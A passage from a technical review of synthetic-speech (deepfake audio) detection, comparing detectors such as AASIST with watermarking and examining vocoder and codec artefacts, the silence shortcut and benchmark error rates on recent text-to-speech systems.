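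If a company keeps its speech generator private, outsiders can't produce samples to train a detector specifically for it, so they depend on the company to build one and share it. This removes much of the independence that makes detection attractive. A general detector such as AASIST keeps that independence, but it has to work on generators that its developers have never had access to.

Neither of these teams used AASIST as a safeguard. Kharitonov and colleagues had their own classifier, and Chen and colleagues named no particular detector. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, an outside evaluation of newer TTS systems, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a standard detector would catch voice clones from Qwen3-TTS and several rivals. They chose the released AASIST checkpoint as the detector "a practitioner would reach for" and used it without retraining it or adjusting its threshold.

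Neither Google's nor Microsoft's team treated detection as sufficient. One called it an initial step, and the other also wanted consent procedures. Anyone who wants to rely on detection alone has to show what they did not, either that general detectors are accurate enough on new generators or that retraining can keep up.

### Marking speech at its source

King doubts that detection can ever be perfect, and thinks other methods can help, either in place of it or alongside it. Part of the reason is that fakes differ from most things classifiers are trained to recognise. People will keep inventing new kinds of fake, including some designed to get past detectors, whereas nobody invents new English vowels to confuse a speech recogniser. King also expects that misleading a detector will, at least initially, be easier than generating speech so natural that no detector could catch it. Attackers can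 therefore evade detection some of the time well before generators are flawless.

False alarms are a separate problem. King argues that with current detectors, any practical threshold will label some real speech as fake.

How often detection fails should depend on how much trouble the attacker takes. King distinguishes three levels of effort:

| Effort | What the attacker does | Prospects for detection, according to King |
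|---|---|---|
| Low | Uses a commercial service to build a custom voice | Good, because the model is known |
| Medium | Makes small changes to an open-source model | Some current detectors fail, but developers can probably fix this |
| High | Modifies a model heavily or builds a new one, perhaps training it for a few thousand dollars | Uncertain, because nobody knows how novel a method has to be |

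The medium level is the most surprising. King cites experiments by Ge, Wang and colleagues in which some detectors failed on speech from generators they had been trained on, after changes that an undergraduate could make. Even a different random seed could matter. If so, "known" and "unknown" generators are not cleanly separate, and having samples from a model may offer less protection than hoped.

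Marking synthetic speech avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on the generator's mistakes, which TTS developers have good reason to remove, if only to make their speech sound better. A developer can keep adding a watermark as the speech improves. King imagines a "good actor", such as a company that dubs videos, which could either tell listeners that the speech is synthetic or hide a watermark in the audio. The law gives such companies a reason to do so. Baroudi and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires disclosure of synthetic audio.

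People worry most about bad actors, and King's high-effort attacker, who builds a new generator to evade detection, will not put a watermark in it. Watermarking is therefore a poor answer to the hardest cases for detection. It makes more sense for new generators from honest developers. When a company launches one, no outside detector has trained on its output, but a watermark can work from the first clip. Watermarking would also cover people who misuse an ordinary service because they lack the skill to do anything else.

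How much watermarks add to detection depends on who makes the fakes. Suppose a detector misses 10% of fakes, and 60% of fakes carry a watermark that a decoder can always read. If the detector is equally good on marked and unmarked speech, the two methods together miss only the unmarked fakes that the detector misses, which are 40% × 10% = 4% of the total. But if the people behind harmful fakes avoid services that add watermarks, so that only 5% of their clips carry one, the combined miss rate is 95% × 10% = 9.5%, hardly better than the detector's 10% alone.

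TTS developers who favour marking tend to want detection too. In *Mega-TTS 2*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Zhejiang University and ByteDance, described a zero-shot system and discussed its possible use for spoofing voices. They suggested that developers should consider building a matching detector, and planned to add watermarks "so that the public can easily tell" which speech is synthetic. They also intended to restrict misuse through the licence. Telling would be easy only if the public had a decoder, or a website or phone that ran one for them, because people can't hear an inaudible mark.

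Arata and Kurihara instead ask whoever puts T5Gemma-TTS into a product to consider watermarks, checks on the speaker's consent and limits on deployment, and they encourage other researchers to work on robust detection. This is a reasonable request, but it relies on the goodwill of everyone who downloads the model. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) similarly recommends considering both watermarking and "evaluated synthetic-speech detection" for any release of its voice-cloning system. The word "evaluated" is useful because it specifies a detector that has been tested, which the VALL-E 2 statement does not.

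*BanglaBox* (2026) describes a Bengali voice-cloning system that adds a watermark to every waveform it generates, so that third parties can recognise its output. This took little extra work because the model it adapts already came with a watermarking tool from the company Resemble AI. The paper contrasts the watermark with a mere "policy disclaimer". The contrast is fair, since a watermark can still help identify the audio if nobody reads the terms of use.

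By contrast, *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish TTS system, acknowledges that its developers don't yet watermark their audio. They keep the weights private, label every response as AI-generated, and require users to state that they have the speaker's consent. For the more elaborate "professional" clones, the speaker also has to read a text live, and the system checks that the voice matches. Instant clones have no such check, so a user can get one by lying about consent. It is also unclear whether the label would stay with a clip that someone saved and shared. A watermark would help because it could identify the clip after the consent rules had failed.

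These statements are better evidence of what developers consider responsible than of what works. Most are a paragraph or two at the end of a technical paper, and only Kharitonov and colleagues included a measured detection accuracy. The statements also suggest that the choice between detection and marking is partly artificial, since a developer can support both. The disagreement is over how much marking adds once detectors are as good as they can be.

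### When the question is whether to believe it

Detection and marking both concern origin. King observes that speech classification tasks of this kind all involve "identifying something about how the speech was made". People who worry about misinformation want to know something else, namely whether a recording will leave its audience with a false belief. The two can come apart in either direction:

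| | Leaves listeners with a true belief | Leaves listeners with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | A reporter describes what happened | A politician lies, or someone reposts an old interview as new |
| Synthetic speech | TTS software reads out an accurate article | A cloned voice announces a decision that nobody made |

A perfect detector would separate the rows of this table but not the columns, and so would a watermark that every generator added and nobody could remove. A "synthetic" label on the accurate article might make people trust it less than they should, while the politician's lie would correctly pass as real speech. On this argument, even flawless versions of both methods would leave the problem of misinformation unsolved, so the argument doesn't depend on any error rate. King's case for marking, by contrast, starts from the errors that detectors make.

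The argument is sound but has limits. In the bottom right-hand cell, the recording's origin is a large part of what makes it misleading. People believe the decision is real because they think they heard the official announce it. If the voice is a clone, the clip is no evidence that the official said anything, and labeling it as a clone removes the main reason to believe the claim. (The official might still have made the same decision, so the label doesn't prove the claim false.) The argument also has little force outside misinformation. A bank that receives a call needs to know whether the speaker is really the account holder, even if everything else the caller says is true.

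How much this matters in practice depends on which cells of the table most misinformation falls into. Perfect labels would leave most of the problem untouched if most misinformation is real speech with false or misleading content, but labels could do a lot of good if cloned voices of public figures cause much of the harm.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about which cues detectors use. Detection can keep working for a long time if detectors respond to small errors that every generator is bound to make, but if they respond to accidents in how a dataset was assembled, even an EER below 1% is weak evidence that they will catch the next fake. King thinks the best current detectors essentially pick up low-level flaws in the waveform, and expects attackers to hide these first. King also points out that neural codecs may replace mp3 and similar formats for online video and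 internet calls. A detector that relied on codec traces would then flag ordinary calls.

Even a genuine flaw in one generator may be absent from another, so it also matters how well the cues carry over. Detection alone is enough only if detectors work well on nearly all generators, including those released last month, while some important gaps would be enough to justify marking. It also matters how quickly developers can retrain a detector that fails on a new generator. A week of failure is a smaller problem than a year, though a week is long enough for a fake to spread before an election.

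How useful a detector's score is in practice also depends on how common fakes are and what other evidence the user has. The SPEAR-TTS classifier was tested on equal numbers of real and synthetic clips. A bank or a social network may see hundreds of real recordings for every fake, and then a modest false alarm rate can produce more wrong accusations than correct ones. A journalist with one suspicious clip can weigh other evidence and may be able to phone somebody to check. The same detector could be adequate for one of these users and harmful for another.

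For watermarks, the calculation above depends on the share of harmful fakes that would carry a readable mark. That share depends on which tools people use to make the fakes and whether the mark survives what they do to the audio afterwards. King calls watermarking a mature technology but says it is hard to know how many speech products and services use it. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the 60% or the 5% in the example is closer to the true share.

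It is also unclear how much a correct label changes. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in telephone scams, argues that technical detection is not enough from the user's point of view. It cites research on people's misconceptions about scam detectors that run on their phones, and on *warning fatigue*, in which people start ignoring alerts after seeing too many. Scams differ from misinformation, but in both cases people have to notice the label, understand it and trust it enough to change their minds. A lower error rate on ASVspoof does not guarantee any of this.

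## Which traces separate real speech from synthetic speech

Recorded human speech starts in the throat and passes through the mouth, a room and a microphone. A speech generator computes a waveform from a compact description of the sound, which leaves regularities that people mostly can't hear. A detector can use these regularities, but it may also learn coincidental patterns in its training data.

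### What vocoders leave behind

Some of the regularities are in the *phase*, the point each frequency component has reached in its cycle at a given moment. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) explains that people are relatively insensitive to phase, so engineers typically built vocoders on a simplified model of the vocal tract. The speech sounded acceptable, but its phases differed from those of a human speaker. Room reflections also scramble the phases of a real recording. *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023) describes an early method that detected this difference with bispectral analysis, which measures how the phases at different frequencies depend on each other. Neural vocoders learn from recordings instead of using a simplified vocal tract, so this explanation applies less directly to them.

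For neural vocoders, the traces at high frequencies are better understood. A vocoder may have to turn about a hundred spectrogram frames a second into 16,000 or more samples, which it does in several *upsampling* layers. Each layer inserts zeros between its input values and then blends neighbouring values with a learned filter. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, show why this can add a faint tone. Suppose that a layer multiplies the number of values by *s*, that its filter has weights *h*, and that its input has a constant value μ. Then:

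- output at position sm + r = μGᵣ, for r from 0 to s − 1
- Gᵣ = h[r] + h[r + s] + h[r + 2s] + …

With s = 2 and the filter (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3), even positions use the first and third weights, which add up to 0.9, and odd positions use the other two, which add up to 0.6. A constant input of 1 therefore comes out as 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and so on, and this alternation is a tone. Such tones can appear at multiples of the rate at which values enter the layer. They vanish if the sums are equal, but training doesn't guarantee that.

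OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system, upsamples by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2 to produce 22,050 samples a second. Its third layer receives 22,050 ÷ (2 × 2) = 5,512.5 values a second, so a tone may appear at 5,512.5 Hz. CosyVoice2, a TTS system, instead ends by adding up short overlapping frames, one every four samples, at 24,000 samples a second, which can produce a tone at 6,000 Hz. A 2,000 Hz fluctuation from an earlier layer can also reappear at 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near both 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in the average spectrum of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings. AASIST could use only the lower peak, because it takes audio at 16,000 samples a second, which contains nothing above 8,000 Hz.

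So at least one kind of trace has a good explanation, but its strength depends on the learned filters and on later processing. Liu and Liu built a small classifier from measurements of these peaks and some broader descriptions of the spectrum. When they trained it on seven generators and tested it on new clips from the same seven, the EER was 0.021%. When they retrained it seven times, leaving out a different generator each time, the EER on the missing generator ranged from 0.014% for CosyVoice to 6.747% for MeloTTS. These error rates may be too low, since the real and synthetic clips came from different datasets and they did not trim silence.

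Other traces are visible in a spectrogram. *GRIDEX* (2026), which presents a model that locates and describes artefacts, lists smeared vowels and consonants, a lack of faint noise in pauses, and copies of low-frequency patterns at high frequencies. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio* (2022) compared eight vocoders and found that Griffin-Lim lost high-frequency detail that the other seven kept.

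### What codecs, flows and diffusion models leave behind

A neural codec also *quantises* speech. Its encoder converts a short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, then replaces the list with the closest entry in a learned codebook, or with a combination of entries. WavTokenizer, for instance, reduces 24,000 samples to 40 to 75 codes (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026, *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*). The decoder has to fill in the detail that the codes leave out.

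Codecs leave traces in the speech they encode. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Moussa and colleagues on three codecs: Lyra-V2, Encodec and the Descript Audio Codec. In that work, a logistic regression on the high-frequency part of the spectrum recognised coded speech about as well as deep networks did, but both failed on data unlike their training data.

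It is less clear that quantisation causes these traces. Codec decoders also upsample, which could cause them too. Liu and Liu derived some of the frequencies they checked from the design of Encodec. Comparing coded with uncoded speech cannot separate the effect of the codebook from that of the decoder.

Training a detector on vocoder output does not enable it to detect codec output. Wu, Tseng and Lee (2024), in *CodecFake*, found that detectors trained on the usual datasets could not detect speech from codec-based generators. They therefore ran speech through a range of codecs and trained detectors to treat the results as fake, which improved detection considerably. *CodecFake+* (2025) takes the same approach, which is convenient because anyone can run recordings through a public codec, while many of the generators are proprietary.

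*Flow* and *diffusion* models turn random noise into speech in a series of steps. King points out that they mainly produce a spectrogram, though some produce a waveform directly. If a separate vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform, the speech can contain the same high-frequency tones as speech from any other system with that vocoder. Any trace of the flow or diffusion model itself would then have to be in the spectrogram, and there is little evidence on such traces.

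### The Voicebox experiment

Some of the best evidence comes from Meta's Voicebox, a flow model that fills gaps in a recording using the surrounding speech and a transcript. It predicts a mel spectrogram, which the HiFi-GAN vocoder turns into a waveform. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) masked 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech sounds in each recording, had Voicebox regenerate them, and trained a convolutional classifier to recognise the resulting recordings.

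They compared the generated clips with two kinds of real speech: the original recordings and *resynthesised* speech, which they made by computing the spectrogram of an original and passing it through HiFi-GAN. Resynthesised speech therefore has a human speaker's words, timing and intonation, but a machine-made waveform. In the table, precision is the share of flagged clips that were generated, and recall is the share of generated clips that the classifier flagged.

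| Speech regenerated | Accuracy, original vs generated | Accuracy, resynthesised vs generated | Precision, resynthesised vs generated | Recall, resynthesised vs generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% | 71.4% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

The classifier easily separated original recordings from generated speech, with perfect scores. But Le and colleagues add that a model can just as easily tell original recordings from resynthesised ones, most likely by recognising artefacts of the vocoder. The perfect scores are therefore no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Voicebox's flow model. A classifier that had learned only to recognise the vocoder, HiFi-GAN, would score equally well, and would also flag real speech that HiFi-GAN had processed.

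The comparison with resynthesised speech removes this cue, because both sets of clips went through the vocoder. At 90%, the precision and recall imply that the classifier missed about 6% of the generated clips and flagged about 13% of the real ones. So the spectrogram does contain its own evidence, but it is much weaker. The lower accuracy at 30% and 50% may be partly due to the method, because the classifier averaged scores from short windows, and many windows in those clips contained no regenerated speech.

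The 82.5% accuracy of Google's SPEAR-TTS classifier can be compared with the Voicebox result because Google's team also passed the real speech through the generator's codec. Le and colleagues had the easier task because they trained their classifier on Voicebox's own output. Neither result shows how well such cues help detect speech from an unrelated generator.

Results on older generators suggest that the earlier stages can matter more. In *Towards Explainable Spoofed Speech Attribution and Detection*, Mishra, Chhibber and colleagues (2025) estimated which components had produced each clip in ASVspoof 2019 and how much each estimate contributed to the final decision. The components that model duration and voice conversion contributed most to telling real from fake, while the waveform generator mattered more for identifying the specific attack. On this dataset, though, some of the duration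 information may have come from silence.

### Silence as a shortcut

Real recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 data tend to have much longer silences at the start and end than synthetic ones. A person who reads a sentence into a microphone leaves a pause. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) suggests that synthetic speech has shorter silences because developers usually trim silence from the recordings used to train TTS systems, so the systems learn to start speaking at once.

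Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start of each clip. Its EER was 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation set. On preliminary test data from the 2021 challenge, its EER was 19.93% for logical access and 17.42% for deepfakes. They also trained a more capable network on untrimmed audio, and trimming the silence from only the evaluation clips raised its EER from 7.35% to 35.32%. For RawNet2, training on trimmed audio raised the EER from 3.61% to 15.50%.

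Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments with AASIST in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*. They removed the pauses within sentences as well as the silence at either end.

| AASIST trained on | AASIST tested on | EER, 2019 | EER, 2021 logical access | EER, 2021 deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with silence | Speech with silence | 1.59% | 7.52% | 16.92% |
| Speech with silence | Speech without silence | 23.8% | 28.66% | 31.20% |
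| Speech without silence | Speech without silence | 21.0% | 27.66% | 27.88% |

The last row is the most worrying because AASIST still failed on many of the unseen generators in the evaluation set, even after retraining on clips without silence. It did learn other cues for the six generators in its training data, on which its EER was 1.34%. But on A10, an unseen neural TTS system, the EER was 1.24% with silence, 51.3% when only the test clips lacked it, and 45.6% after retraining. This is some of the strongest evidence that AASIST's results on the 2019 data overstate what it learned about synthetic speech.

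Silence also helps explain why AASIST found voice conversion harder than TTS. Conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses. Zhang and colleagues scored each clip by the share of it that was silent. The EER was 0.39% on A10 but between 46% and 48% on A17, A18 and A19, the three conversion attacks. In 2021, AASIST had its highest error rates on A17 and A18.

Some of the information in silence is legitimate evidence, though. Real pauses contain breathing, small mouth noises and microphone hiss, which generators often reproduce badly. Zhang and colleagues replaced the silence with zeros, which kept its length but removed its content, and retrained AASIST. Its EER rose by 57% in relative terms on the 2019 evaluation set, but fell by 5.1% on the 2021 deepfake set. The sound of a pause is evidence of how a machine produced it, while its length may only reflect how somebody edited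 the clips. Removing every pause removes both and disrupts the speech's rhythm, so the effect of the shortcut alone may be smaller than the figures in the table.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, used a gentler method, removing silence only at the ends of clips. To test whether a self-supervised front end avoids the problem, they kept one such model, WavLM, fixed and trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers. When the classifiers were trained on untrimmed clips, trimming the test clips raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. With one classifier on the fourth layer, the EER rose from 1.48% to 7.75%, and training on trimmed clips lowered it only to 5.99%.

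Outside the laboratory, the silence shortcut can perform about as badly as chance, or worse. In-the-Wild is a collection of real and fake clips of public figures from publicly available sources. Its median opening silence is 0.00 seconds for real clips and 0.24 seconds for fakes, the opposite of the ASVspoof pattern. When Elabid and Arar trained classifiers on silence in ASVspoof and tested them on In-the-Wild, the EER was between 49% and 58%. Attackers can also exploit the shortcut, since Zhang and colleagues found that adding silence to both ends of a fake could fool detectors.

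Training on more data may not stop a detector from relying on non-speech regions. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) found that combining datasets did not remove this dependence unless the training method addressed it. Trimming those regions removed it but made the detector considerably less accurate overall.

Silence is the best-studied accidental cue, but not the only one. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) examined 39 datasets in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* and found that many take their real speech from the same few collections. A detector may learn the sound of one collection and then appear to do well on a new dataset that reuses it. A watermark that only the synthetic clips contain could become another accidental cue.

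### Small changes to a known generator

Even a genuine trace may be specific to one version of a generator. King's warning about small changes to known generators comes from experiments by Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Spoofing attack augmentation*. They trained several versions of VITS, a TTS system that converts text to a waveform with a single network. They then trained detectors on speech from one version and tested them on speech from the others, using the same real speech throughout.

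| Speech in the test | RawNet2 EER | AASIST EER | SSL-AASIST EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version as in training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different random seed | 7.93% | 1.20% | 0% |
| Different training recordings | 8.50% | 2.43% | 0.03% |
| Spectrogram with 40 bands instead of 80 | 6.27% | 0.50% | 0.07% |

The VITS versions trained with different seeds had the same design and training recordings, yet RawNet2's equal error rate rose from zero to nearly 8%, and to 18% in the worst combination. RawNet2 had evidently learned details of one trained network instead of anything common to VITS.

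AASIST and its self-supervised descendant mostly remained accurate in this experiment, so it is weaker evidence against them than a summary might suggest. But the changes were modest, and an attacker who knew about a detector could search for changes that cause more errors. Ge and colleagues also found a simple remedy. After they trained AASIST on three versions of VITS together, its EER on the fourth was 0%.

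These results fit those of *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms* (2023), which found that a vocoder's architecture left a strong fingerprint and its training set-up a weaker one. A detector that uses the architecture's fingerprint should still work when a vocoder is retrained with a different seed, but it may fail when developers adopt a new architecture.

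### When real speech carries the same traces

Cuccovillo and colleagues object to relying on vocoder and codec traces at all. They argue that most detectors trained on labelled data respond to *neural encoding*, in which a neural network converts a compact representation into a waveform, rather than to synthesis itself. Neural encoding has been rare in real recordings so far, but like King, they think neural codecs may replace conventional ones.

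The Voicebox experiment supports the first step of this argument well, though the silence results show that detectors also pick up traces other than encoding. To test the consequence, Cuccovillo and colleagues passed the real clips in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set through several neural codecs and left the fakes unchanged. The self-supervised detectors they tried became significantly less accurate with every codec except the Descript one. This also suggests that an attacker could easily discredit a genuine recording by running it through a codec.

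Abdullah and colleagues ran both real and fake speech through seven codecs, so coding alone could not distinguish them. The released AASIST's EER on the 2019 data rose from 0.83% to an average of 7.54%, ranging from 1.62% with the Descript codec to 18.15% with WavTokenizer. The increase seems to depend on how much a codec discards. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that neural codecs do far more harm than conventional ones, but their figures for AASIST are less clear, because conventional compression at 12 kilobits a second raised its EER to 13.13%, worse than the average for the neural codecs.

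The detectors trained on codec-processed speech labelled as fake did worst. On another dataset, Fake-or-Real, one of them had an EER of 1.01% on uncompressed clips and an average of 51.2% after neural coding. The training that Wu and colleagues used to catch codec-based generators can therefore also make a detector classify ordinary compressed speech as fake.

Passing speech through a codec can also hide fakes. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), codecs designed to reproduce sound caused detection errors mainly on real speech, while X-Codec, which puts more emphasis on meaning, caused relatively more errors on fakes.

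### Possible replies

Cuccovillo and colleagues recommend running real training clips through the same codecs and vocoders as the fakes, and still labelling them real. They think an ideal detector would classify every clip in CodecFake as natural, because people spoke the words. Wu and colleagues label the same clips as fake. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) found that the fake label worked better for codecs designed mainly for synthesis, but it did not find a good way to label audio from codecs that are good at both synthesis and compression, where the dispute matters most.

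Abdullah and colleagues instead trained a detector to ignore coding. It receives each clip in its original form and after coding, and training minimises:

- total loss = classification loss + 0.7 × average distance between the features of the two versions

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of features. This pushes the network to give both versions similar features, so that the classifier can't use the difference. The average EER on coded speech was 12.77%, compared with 28.67% for existing detectors, a large improvement but still about one error in eight. The training data included all seven codecs in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a codec it wasn't trained on.

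One-class training, which draws a tight boundary around real speech, is a sensible way to detect speech from new generators. A typical version turns each clip into a vector and measures the cosine of the angle between that vector and a learned direction that represents real speech. Training might require a cosine above 0.9 for real clips and below 0.2 for fakes. But real speech from an unfamiliar codec may also fall outside the boundary, so the method doesn't help with calls compressed by a codec unless the real training clips include some.

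Self-supervised features help in other ways, as SSL-AASIST's results on altered versions of VITS show, but they don't resolve this objection by themselves. The detectors that failed in Cuccovillo and colleagues' test had self-supervised front ends, and Elabid and Arar found the silence shortcut in self-supervised features too. A front end that preserves much of the information about speech will probably also preserve traces of coding, so the classifier has to learn not to use them.

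Cues from *prosody*, the rhythm, stress and melody of speech, hardly depend on the waveform generator. Older TTS systems often produced a pitch curve that was too smooth, and unit selection could make the pitch jump where two recorded pieces were joined. Cuccovillo and colleagues describe newer methods that look for anomalies in emotional expression, in the resonances of the vocal tract, or in the small irregularities of pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. A codec good enough for phone calls should preserve many of these cues. For Cuccovillo and colleagues, the main advantage of these methods is that people can understand the reasons for a decision, which may matter in court. But normal prosody varies between languages, and TTS developers are working hard to make synthetic prosody more natural.

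A detector can also compare a suspicious clip with known recordings of the supposed speaker. This method needs no examples of fakes, so it doesn't depend on which generators existed when it was trained. It could suit a head of state with hours of public speeches, though old recordings or a different microphone can cause false alarms. Early versions measured how similar the two voices were, assuming that a clone would not be close enough. That is risky, because synthetic speech already passed speaker verification when it still sounded poor. Later versions compare narrower features, such as how the person pronounces individual speech sounds, but they work only when the listener knows whose voice it is supposed to be and has recordings of that person.

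## How detectors fare on newer text-to-speech systems

The released AASIST checkpoint does about as well as guessing on speech from recent generators. Larger detectors trained on the same ASVspoof data usually do better, but they still fail badly on some systems. Some detectors trained on newer and more varied speech have error rates of a few percent or less. However, outsiders often can't find out whether the training data included the generators used in the test, so these low error rates are harder to interpret than the high ones.

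### The 2021 checkpoint

The Speech Anti-Spoofing Arena is a public leaderboard for detectors, separate from the similarly named Speech DF Arena. Contributors upload a detector's score for every clip in a test set, and an automatic check recalculates the EER from those scores. The checkpoint that Jung and colleagues released has these results:

| Test set | Source of the fake speech | EER |
|---|---|---|
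| ASVspoof 2019 logical access | 13 TTS and VC systems | 0.83% |
| ASVspoof 2021 logical access | The same 13, sent over phone and internet lines | 12.35% |
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake | More than 100 algorithms, with compression | 17.04% |
| In-the-Wild (2022) | Undocumented fakes of public figures | 43.01% |
| CD-ADD | Not named in the Arena's record | 51.05% |
| SONAR (2024) | Nine synthesis platforms, including leading TTS providers | 57.61% |

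SONAR has 3,948 clips (korallll, *submissions*), CD-ADD has 20,786 (Speech Antispoofing Benchmarks, *Add AASIST submission*), and the 2021 logical access set has 181,566 (korallll, *Add AASIST submission*). On SONAR, the fake clips tended to score as more genuine than the real speech.

Li, Chen and Wei (2024), in *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, built SONAR because detection methods had not kept pace with speech generators. They concluded that the difficulty of detection depends more on how realistic the synthetic speech is than on its language.

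In 2022, when the In-the-Wild collection appeared, researchers already reported that detectors with near-perfect results on ASVspoof could do worse than chance on other data. A later collection, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains fakes that circulated online in 2024. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* that the AUC of audio detectors was about 50% lower on this later collection than on earlier benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so half of a near-perfect value is close to chance. Both collections are now too old to show how detectors handle the generators of 2025 and 2026.

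Even for one generator, results can depend on the voice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AUDETER*, ran the released AASIST on speech from OpenVoice V2 in five of its default voices. The average EER was 25.5% for the easiest voice and 60.1% for the hardest. They measured 43.02% on In-the-Wild, almost exactly the Arena's figure, so a mistake in running the network is unlikely to explain the poor results.

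The most recent evidence comes from a Podonos benchmark of speech from about 25 current TTS and voice-cloning systems, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's results of 29 October 2026. On a set where half the clips were real, AASIST classified 48.17% correctly, missing 51.1% of the fakes and flagging 52.6% of the real clips as fake. The EER must lie between these two error rates, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

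### Detectors trained on ASVspoof data

The checkpoint is small and five years old, so its failure doesn't show that larger related models would fail too. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight detectors on ten newer generators without retraining the detectors. The seven TTS systems, all released or updated in 2025, are VoxCPM 1.5, Qwen3-TTS, GLM-TTS, FlashLabs Chroma, VibeVoice, CosyVoice 3 and Chatterbox. The three voice conversion systems, Seed-VC, OpenVoice v2 and RVC v2, date from 2023 to 2025.

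The generators produced 4,600 clips in English and Spanish, of which 3,000 came from voice conversion. Sharma and Wang made ten processed versions of each clip, for example by adding noise or compressing it, which gave 50,600 synthetic clips in all. The 3,028 real clips came from two public collections, one for each language.

| Detector | Training data | EER, all clips | EER, TTS | EER, VC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
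| AASIST2 | ASVspoof 2019 | 57.86% | 61.2% | 49.9% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 39.16% | 43.7% | 38.4% |
| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2021 deepfake | 47.03% | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| AST-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 28.98% | 20.9% | 29.8% |
| Wav2Vec2-ASVspoof5 | ASVspoof 5 | 51.53% | 50.6% | 53.5% |
| Wav2Vec2-DF | Mixed deepfakes | 55.51% | 59.3% | 49.2% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Mixed deepfakes | 44.38% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
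| ECAPA-TDNN | VoxCeleb (speaker recognition) | 43.22% | 28.5% | 52.5% |

The TTS and VC columns seem to cover only the unprocessed clips, because for most detectors the average of the two columns is close to the EER on those clips.

AASIST2 and Wav2Vec2-AASIST were both trained on ASVspoof 2019, so they are the fairest comparison in the table. Wav2Vec2-AASIST, which has a self-supervised front end, had an EER almost 19 percentage points lower, but still made errors on nearly two clips in five. Newer training data did not reliably help. The best detector, AST-ASVspoof5, is a spectrogram-based transformer trained on ASVspoof 5, but a wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on the same dataset did slightly worse than chance.

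ECAPA-TDNN is a speaker verification model that was not trained to detect fakes. Sharma and Wang used it to measure how far each clip was from the average of some real speech, a very simple one-class method. This method had the second-lowest EER on TTS, with 10.2% on GLM-TTS and 11.5% on CosyVoice 3. On OpenVoice v2, however, its EER was 62.7%, perhaps because voice conversion keeps much of the original human speech. The hardest generator to detect overall was Seed-VC, on which every detector had an EER of at least 41%.

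The next table shows the EER in percent for each kind of processing, with the detectors ordered by their EER on unprocessed clips. "W2V" stands for Wav2Vec2, and the noise levels are signal-to-noise ratios, so 10 dB is noisier than 20 dB.

| Processing | AST-ASVspoof5 | W2V-Large | W2V-AASIST | ECAPA-TDNN | RawNet2 | W2V-ASVspoof5 | W2V-DF | AASIST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 39.9 | 41.0 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
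| AAC, 128 kbps | 31.8 | 37.9 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 48.4 | 39.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| White noise, 10 dB | 17.4 | 61.2 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 27.9 | 52.5 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| White noise, 20 dB | 18.3 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 49.8 | 68.9 | 59.0 |
| Babble noise, 15 dB | 25.7 | 45.1 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 46.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 |
| Down to 8 kHz and back | 29.5 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 42.0 | 59.1 |
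| Resampled at 16 kHz (control) | 27.1 | 39.7 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| 10% faster | 26.1 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| 10% slower | 30.2 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Volume normalised | 28.5 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 56.7 |

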